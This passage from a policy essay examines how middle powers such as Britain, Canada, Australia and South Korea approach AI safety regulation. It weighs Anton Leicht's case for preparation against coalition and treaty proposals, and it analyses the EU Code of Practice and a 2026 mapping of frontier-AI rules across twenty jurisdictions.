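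Adoption also grew quickly without the law that Labour had promised. According to the Office for National Statistics, the share of British businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from about 12 per cent in late 2023 to 35 per cent in June 2026. Forty-one per cent reported no barrier to adopting it, and those that reported one were more likely to mention cost or a lack of expertise than regulation. Most use was shallow, so distrust may still keep companies from giving AI more important work. The AI Security Institute existed for almost the whole period, but the figures do not show whether it helped adoption.

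Ordinary reliability seems to matter more than catastrophic risk. In YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*, 65 per cent of the small firms asked about barriers chose reliability and accuracy, and 51 per cent chose data security and privacy. A government could respond by certifying office software without acting on frontier models. Canada's planned trust label is a measure of this kind.

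The trust argument is therefore useful for persuading an economic ministry to pay for a small testing body, but it is a weak basis for a law on severe risks. Advocates who rely on it are also left with little argument if adoption rises quickly without new safeguards. They can avoid this by presenting severe risks as the reason to act and faster adoption as a possible benefit.

### The case for putting deployment first

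In *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue that Britain and Canada can't keep up with the United States and China in building larger models, and don't need to. They say that for most purposes a model nearly as good as the best is enough, if hospitals, factories and shipyards use it well. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers' global standing* reaches a similar conclusion but puts more emphasis on open models.

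The argument is a good reason for a middle power to fund skills and applications before a national frontier model. It gives less support for neglecting safety, and the paper doesn't use it to justify that. The paper calls safety "the tracks" on which adoption moves and recommends that the British and Canadian institutes share staff and test methods. But sharing tests of products that governments want to buy doesn't settle who can stop a foreign company from releasing a dangerous model.

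Compliance costs are a stronger objection. A rule that requires documents and audits costs a ten-person company proportionately more than a large one, and money spent on lawyers can't be spent on improving products. This is a strong argument against broad rules for every company that uses AI. Duties on a handful of frontier developers cost far less in total, although the developers could pass on the cost or release models later in countries with stricter rules. Clear rules can also help businesses adopt AI. Among the British businesses that planned to adopt it, 43 per cent told DSIT's researchers that unclear regulation was holding them back, and some businesses asked for clearer rules and industry standards.

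Ministers also worry that companies will invest elsewhere. This is most plausible for data centres, which a company can build in another country if the first one takes too long to approve them or adds expensive conditions. A duty on anyone who sells a frontier model in the country is less likely to drive investment away, because the duty would still apply if the company moved its data centres abroad. A company could still threaten to cancel an unrelated investment, and a government that had already announced the jobs would find it hard to refuse its demands.

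Trade pressure is probably the most serious risk for a country that exports a lot to the United States. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. These disputes show that Washington could retaliate against a duty to report dangerous incidents, though not that it would, since they were about taxes and market rules. A trade minister still has to consider the car or steel workers whom retaliation would hurt.

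Advocates can reduce that risk by asking for duties that apply equally to domestic and foreign developers and that several countries adopt together. Rules close to what companies have already promised are also harder to describe as an attack on American business. These steps do not remove the imbalance of power, and advocates who tell a trade ministry that there is no risk will lose credibility with it.

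### Present harms

Discrimination, sexualised deepfakes and AI-assisted scams already have victims, who can speak to ministers and journalists. Groups that work on these harms share some demands with people who fear severe harm from frontier AI, but the two camps compete for the attention of the same officials.

The two sides agreed most easily on Australia's safety institute. Before the government announced it in November 2025, the Business Council of Australia, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia and a youth mental health organisation had all called for one. Each could imagine the institute working on its own concerns, and none had to give anything up. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, later reported strong support at an AI safety forum for a much larger institute budget. They also wanted a digital duty of care, which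 would require online services to protect their users from harm.

Agreement gets harder once the groups have to write a law. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) asked for an AI safety act and an independent AI Safety Commission, which a frontier safety group might also request. It also wanted a moratorium on approving very large data centres, a federal human rights act, stronger privacy law and a veto for local councils. A safety charity that endorsed the whole package would gain many new opponents, but if it supported only the commission, it might appear to be using its allies.

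The Australian government has tried to avoid choosing between near-term and frontier AI risks. The *Keep Australians safe* chapter of its National AI Plan, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers AI safety science alongside consumer protection and online harms. The responsible minister, Andrew Charlton, argued in a speech that good policy considers both kinds of risk "without letting either one crowd out the other". He said that regulators are used to dealing with near-term harms, but that frontier risks require governments to act before the evidence is complete.

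Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its concerns in 2025, which left civil liberties groups with little reason to defend it. Canada instead put present harms first, partly because ministers could build on earlier bills on online harms and privacy. A law requiring incident reports and independent audits could serve both civil liberties groups and safety advocates, provided they agree early on which systems and incidents it covers.

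### Defence

Armed forces have a strong interest in testing because they want AI that works and that an enemy can't sabotage, but they also worry that a rival will move faster. Britain's defence chief, Richard Knighton, warned that the country would lose future wars if it didn't adopt AI more quickly, as City AM's *UK defence chief* reports. He announced a task force that reports directly to him and can bypass the usual procurement and recruitment rules, which are also where officials would normally insist on a safety test.

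Chatham House (2026) suggests that high defence spending and an investment boom in AI with civilian and military uses could help middle powers catch up with the leaders. A defence ministry that buys AI to build a domestic industry has less reason to reject a local product over a poor test result.

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) contrasts governments that want to field military AI quickly with those that want legal checks and human control first. The American military strategy of 2026 calls for frontier models to be in operational use within 30 days of public release. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Allies whose forces have to work with American systems may end up using software that has not passed the checks they publicly support.

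The main international effort to agree on limits on military AI has lost support. The Netherlands and South Korea led a series of summits on responsible military AI, and more than 60 countries endorsed the results in both 2023 and 2024. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggests one reason is that such efforts are drifting away from what armed forces want, which is practical help in using AI safely and effectively.

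Alliances have worked better on that practical level. Britain used its defence budget to pay for its programmes on biological threats and incidents involving AI agents. The RUSI contributors propose that Britain and Canada test military AI together in realistic exercises and use the results when deciding what to buy. Ariga goes further and proposes that members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, require audits and incident reports before a supplier can join shared projects. This could give Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands some say over American systems, because the United States needs their chips and machines. But Washington would have to accept conditions that its own strategy treats as a source of delay.

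Safety advocates who work with defence ministries may gain money and access for work on the risks of cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, but peace and human rights groups may then see them as helping to build better weapons. Advocates can limit this risk by deciding beforehand which uses they will refuse to work on, such as weapons that select their own targets.

### Development needs

Governments of poorer and middle-income countries have more immediate uses for their money than testing AI systems for loss of control. In *Caught in the AI crossfire*, published in Modern Diplomacy, Guilherme Schneider warns that Latin America could become a source of data and cheap labelling work, and a customer for other countries' surveillance systems. He adds that talk of an AI race makes it harder for leaders there to argue for putting rules first "without appearing naïve or defeatist".

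The trust argument is also weaker in these countries. Four in five people in the emerging economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed already used AI regularly, so a minister in Nigeria or Indonesia has little reason to think that distrust is holding back the economy. Electricity, skills and the price of computing power are more likely obstacles.

Attempts at an alliance have often failed because safety advocates arrived with their own agenda, as they did at India's 2026 summit. Funders of work on middle powers have concentrated on rich countries, so there are few local specialists elsewhere to connect frontier risks with a finance ministry's immediate problems.

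Control over imported systems is more promising common ground. Schneider imagines a city that buys cameras and predictive policing software on credit from a foreign supplier. When civil society groups ask about false matches or discrimination, officials learn that the code is a trade secret and that they could lose financing and updates if they challenge the system. Residents would benefit from a contract that gave the city the right to inspect and test the system, and to switch it off without losing its data. Such a contract would also give the country's officials their first experience of testing an AI system that its maker would rather keep closed.

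## What to ask of a middle power, and what has reached law

A city that insists on the right to test its cameras and switch them off is governing a product it has bought. Many safety advocates want national governments to go further and influence how American and Chinese companies build their most capable models, by setting conditions for selling in their markets, forming coalitions or signing treaties. Others who worry about the same risks think middle powers can't affect frontier development and should use their limited time to prepare for AI that somebody else will build.

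The dispute is partly about values and partly about facts, such as how many countries without a frontier developer have passed laws that bind the companies building frontier models.

### Leicht's case for preparation

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made the case for preparation in January 2026. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argued that advocates treat middle powers as a way to change what American laboratories do, and that this no longer works. He includes market rules in this criticism. A condition on selling a model in Europe doesn't legally control how a company trains its models, but the company has to change its training if Europe is too valuable to leave and a separate European model is too expensive to build. He thinks the EU intended this.

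His argument has five premises, most of which evidence could confirm or refute.

| Premise | Support he gives | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to change US development from outside are failing | Delays to the EU AI Act; powerful officials who have never heard of the red-lines appeal at the UN | Empirical about the past, a forecast about future enforcement |
| Such attempts will get harder | Rules for foreign companies worked best when few politicians were watching, as with EU data protection law | Empirical, but based on few cases |
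| Making them costs advocates credibility | Americans attack safety ideas as "European-style"; politicians at home see advocates putting the world before the country | Empirical, with no survey or named example |
| Advocates can't do everything | Few skilled people, limited money and a shared reputation | Empirical |
| Preparation is more tractable and also reduces severe risks | Growing defence budgets, weak protection against misuse, exposed economies | Partly empirical, partly a judgement about which risks matter most |

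Leicht concedes that the rules for general-purpose models are the soundest part of the EU's law, but he doubts they will survive once they become expensive. An American developer could then ask Washington for help, and the EU would have to decide whether enforcement was worth a trade dispute. Much depends on this forecast, which nobody can check until the EU tries to enforce a costly duty.

The premise about credibility has the least support. Leicht reports that some groups now working on sovereignty keep quiet and avoid association with the rest of the safety movement, but he doesn't name them. His most concrete example is that advocates have hesitated to support European computing centres and models because these might add another competitor to the race, and a minister who wants such a centre would presumably notice that hesitation.

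Preparation, as Leicht describes it, matters for safety in several ways. Criminals and terrorists may target rich countries with weak defences, and a government that can't regulate the models has to pay for protection instead. Income may move from local workers to American companies that the workers' government can't tax. Countries that feel they are losing may start conflicts or cut off chip supplies to halt AI.

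By June 2026 his recommendations had become largely economic. He wanted middle powers to build data centres for American companies in return for access to any model sold in the United States, to screen foreign bids to buy advanced factories, and to make their labour markets more flexible. As a last resort, allied democracies could build their own frontier model for about 500 billion US dollars over four years, though he doubted they would. Safety groups know a good deal about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but have no obvious advantage in labour law or factory takeovers.

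Changing course would also expose advocates to controversy. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) attacks the idea that Europe should offer almost anything for access to American models, including energy and permitting incentives for large cloud companies. Advocates who recommended such deals would be taking sides in that argument and could lose credibility with those who agree with Caffarra.

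The two camps also disagree about where the danger comes from. Better cyber defences in Germany will not reassure someone who thinks the main risk is that an American company will lose control of an AI system. Leicht would do this work on defences even if it made governments less interested in safety regulation.

In a reply to Leicht that uses Nigeria as an example, Oladimeji argues that advocates don't have to choose. An official in Abuja who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians better and is also more useful in negotiations at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. This is a good argument for training officials, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to use its bargaining power for safety rules or for access to models.

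### A coalition without the superpowers

Leicht's main example of an honest but hopeless plan comes from ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI safety company. They propose that middle powers sign a binding agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China to join.

The proposal starts from a forecast in an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, that once AI does most AI research, the best system will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power can't win such a race or stop it alone. Its default is to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". But even a loyal ally might lose control of its own AI system, and the middle power would have no say in preventing that. On this view, joining other countries to stop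 the race is therefore in a middle power's national interest.

The agreement would work in stages:

1. It takes effect once its members account for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.
2. Members accept limits on dangerous AI research and a system for verifying them.
3. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
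4. If an outsider crosses agreed red lines, all members impose the same penalties together, from tighter export controls to embargoes and full economic isolation.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The designers expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so both might prefer cooperating to racing.

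The population threshold is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together account for well over a fifth of the world economy but less than a tenth of the world's population. The coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The governments of these more populous countries have mostly treated frontier safety as a low priority, and few advocates work there.

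For verification, the proposal relies on work such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

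MIRI also argues that such an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers control some of this, including Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. However, American companies dominate chip design and cloud services, so a coalition without the United States could slow the leaders but would not meet MIRI's condition.

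Leicht objects that the plan gives countries no way out once they commit, and that any member could gain a lot by defecting. Washington could, for example, promise one government an exemption from tariffs and leave the others to bear the cost. The designers have suggested heavy penalties for defectors, but these would also make governments more reluctant to join. It is even harder to imagine a cabinet approving the self-defence clause, because it could mean treating research inside a nuclear-armed state as an attack.

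ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), answers the charge of neglecting national interests in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Leicht replies that even if this is true, nobody has got very far in convincing governments of it. ControlAI's British signatories count as some progress, but they endorsed a request for binding regulation, which is much milder than economic warfare against an ally.

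In March, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, and in June he said that a ban on superintelligence was too vague to carry out. But he thought governments might usefully ban closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors too quickly for officials to monitor.

Others would use the same supply-chain leverage for a different purpose. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to frontier AI before they consider building their own model. Forethought wants them to exploit America's need for their help against China. It is easier to persuade a trade ministry to back either plan than a ban, but both would use up the bargaining power needed to negotiate one.

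### The EU's Code of Practice and the cost of a second model

The EU's AI Act is a less dramatic way to affect foreign developers. The Astralis Foundation, in its funding call, credits the Act with the first binding rules for frontier companies. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Unless the developer rebuts that presumption, it must test the model against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, among other duties.

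The Act describes these duties briefly, and the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the details. Its safety and security chapter lists the risks a developer should assess, including major accidents, loss of control, and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

The Code is detailed, but signing it is voluntary and its legal force is limited. According to Schwab and colleagues, companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only a formal European standard would give them a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists for these models. A 2026 amendment to the Act removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to everyone, so the Code binds only the companies that sign it. The shorter duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs.

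The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It has hired METR, a research group that tests frontier models, to help it assess loss of control, so safety-focused researchers help apply the law as well as argue for it. But the Office may have too few staff to do its job, which could leave companies to decide in practice what the Code requires.

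Supporters hope the Code will improve models everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that customising a model for each market is costly. If so, a company that signs would follow the Code worldwide.

Christoph (2026), whom they also cite, disagrees. EU data protection law spread because companies had to rebuild their databases and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is building the model, which can stay the same while its documentation varies by country. A company can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else a page of basic information.

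Comparing costs shows when each argument holds. Suppose following a rule worldwide would cost a developer *W* a year, keeping a separate European version would cost *S*, and European sales earn a profit of *R* before either cost.

- If *W* is smaller than *S* and *R*, the developer follows the rule everywhere.
- If *S* is smaller than *W* and *R*, it makes a separate version for Europe.
- If *R* is smaller than *W* and *S*, it leaves the European market.

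For paperwork, *S* is close to zero, so Christoph is right. Filters that block some requests are also fairly cheap to vary by country. A rule that changes how a company trains its model is harder to vary, because training a second frontier model could cost more than complying with the rule. Protection against theft is also hard to vary by country, since a thief who steals a copy of the model in California can use it anywhere. Christoph makes such an exception for frontier models, if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

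If a test done for EU regulators reveals a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, users in Brazil benefit too, but the Brazilian government may never see the report. The EU's rules can therefore make a model safer for other countries without giving their officials the evidence they would need to regulate it.

*R* also limits how far the EU can go. A developer that finds a rule too expensive can delay its European release and wait for businesses there to complain, or ask the US government to step in. Leicht raises this objection, and the cost comparison supports him to the extent that cheap duties are most likely to survive. He also doubts that the transparency gained was worth the effort, since California's SB 53 already requires some of it.

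Leicht, a critic of the safety movement, credits its advocates with a substantial role in passing the AI Act. That credit suits his argument, because it makes them responsible for an unpopular law. Some advocates reply that the law would have passed anyway and that they only tried to improve it.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

The best evidence on what other middle powers have done is the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' publications in nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU for rules on general-purpose AI. They relied only on the original texts, which included strategies, guidance and bills as well as laws. They interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and asked outside experts to check their reports on the other seventeen.

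They found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, which they sorted into four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

They also recorded completed searches that found nothing, so that readers could tell a country without a rule from one nobody had examined.

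Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas according to the abstract, but fifteen according to the conclusion. The difference may be due to Taiwan, which has an evaluation rule in the summary table but none in the text. The result on legal force is clearer, with only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of these, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

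The abstract also states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The detailed results contradict this by classifying Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty. Either way, at most two of the 136 provisions on evaluation legally require a developer to have its model evaluated.

The table gives examples from Asia, Africa and Latin America as of 30 July 2026.

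| Jurisdiction | Notable provisions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A law with risk and evaluation duties for AI businesses, including developers | The law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents |
| Japan | Purchasing guidelines that require checks before release and after major updates | They reach only companies that sell to the government |
| Singapore | Detailed public methods for testing AI systems | Companies don't have to use them |
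| India | Online platforms must report certain illegal material or lose legal protection | No reporting duty for developers |
| Kenya | A bill with duties for providers and an AI commissioner who could enforce them | Parliament has not passed it |
| Nigeria | A bill under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors | Parliament has not passed it, and it has no bans or reporting duty |
| South Africa | None, after the government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 | Everything |
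| Brazil | Binding rules for AI in the courts, with incidents reported within 72 hours | A general AI bill has been before the legislature for over three years |
| Chile | A 2024 bill with mandatory evaluations | The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it |
| Peru | A criminal law that bans some uses of AI | Nothing on risk assessment, evaluation or reporting |

South Korea's law shows how the definition of a covered model can limit a law's scope. Its threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed risky in the EU but fall outside South Korea's definition.

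Companies sometimes follow government guidance even when it isn't legally binding. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, businesses at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. Banks in the United Arab Emirates follow the central bank's guidance because they could lose their licences. This pressure depends on an existing relationship between a regulator and a local company, and few of these governments have such a relationship with a frontier developer.

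Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Most of the others can measure a danger and publish a report about it.

The rules on reporting incidents are even weaker. Schwab and colleagues consider a reporting duty enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions include both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Two come from the EU and the third covers Brazil's courts. No binding rule requires anyone to report a near miss. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal did little damage, so many of the duties in the mapping might not have covered it.

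Supporters of a treaty would also find few national laws to build on. Of the 127 bans, 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful result. One ban concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Even governments that address the same danger, loss of control, describe it in incompatible ways. An Australian state limits self-replication and asks for kill switches, India wants humans to approve critical actions, and the EU's Code specifies when developers should not proceed. The study excluded defence and national security rules, so it may have missed stricter bans.

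### What the mapping can settle

The results give Leicht some support. After several years of summits, open letters and draft laws, only two of the twenty jurisdictions have binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted the most demanding obligations outside the EU, but none has enacted them.

Schwab and colleagues go further and conclude that these governments have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends", because most of their rules apply to people who use, buy or distribute AI. This misreads Leicht, who wants governments to invest in defences against misuse, protect their economies and think seriously about strategy. A rule requiring a Brazilian court to audit its software governs deployment, but it doesn't protect hospitals from a cyberattack or keep income in the country. The mapping also leaves out security policy and measures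 to share AI's economic benefits, so it can't show whether any government has followed his advice.

South Korea is the best example for the other side. It has no frontier developer by the study's definition and depends on the United States for its defence, yet it passed a law with duties for developers. Advocates could also make a modest request that needs no treaty. A parliament that already funds an evaluation body could require developers to report serious incidents to that body by a fixed deadline, or give a regulator the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps on their own before anyone agrees on international red lines.

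The mapping cannot show whether advocates caused any of these rules. If a country has no duty for developers, its government may have rejected the idea, or nobody may have proposed it. Britain has some of the most active safety groups in the world, but its twelve binding provisions are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to the developer of a general-purpose model. South Korea passed its law with much less pressure from people worried about catastrophe. Two countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast is a reason for caution about claiming that more campaigning leads to more law.

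The study also does not show whether companies obey the rules. It records only what a document requires, so its data do not distinguish a duty that nobody enforces from one that has changed a developer's behaviour. Its categories draw heavily on the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU appears to have the most complete rules.

### Leicht's premises after the events of 2026

The researchers stopped collecting data on 30 July, before Australia promised a regulator for frontier developers and Britain proposed powers to investigate AI incidents. If Australia's parliament passes the planned law, Australia will be the third jurisdiction with binding duties for these developers. These plans weaken any claim that governments have lost interest in regulating from outside. They don't yet refute Leicht's narrower claim that such rules fail once they burden an American company.

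Leicht's claim that regulating foreign technology works best when few politicians or voters are watching looks less secure. In Australia, ministers promised stricter rules because a breach had put AI in the news. Chatham House argued in June that the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model had opened a "rare window" for middle powers to prepare for a crisis together, because officials could see the threat and companies were willing to cooperate. Leicht was mainly thinking of geopolitical attention, which makes governments protective of their own companies and afraid of retaliation. An accident instead makes voters want protection. Governments felt both pressures in 2026, and Leicht may have underestimated the pressure from voters.

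Leicht was largely right about American power. In May he predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective", and a month later Washington cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. In September the White House also delayed British testing of new models by asking the developers to hold it up.

But the cut-off is awkward for Leicht's own programme too. In *The Race Worth Winning*, a February essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Dean Ball argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country can't do that with a model it is not allowed to use. Leicht had pointed out a year earlier, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, that every strategy open to middle powers depends on access that the great powers control. His later proposal to trade data centres for access is meant to solve this,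 and it assumes that American companies would lobby hard for their foreign customers and that Washington would listen.

The evidence on credibility is mixed. ControlAI's call for a ban didn't stop ministers in London from listening to the AI Security Institute. In Canada, by contrast, Yoshua Bengio didn't get the law he asked for but won public money for LawZero, which ministers presented as a national champion. Safety work did best there when it served a national goal, which is close to what Leicht would predict.

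His claim that advocates have to choose between the two kinds of work fits Australia least well. Good Ancestors promoted a safety institute there partly on economic grounds, and someone who favoured preparation could support it as a form of national capacity. A year later the government chose the institute to assess models under the planned law, so the same modest request served both sides. Canada has also spent money on similar capacity, but this has not led to any duties for frontier developers.
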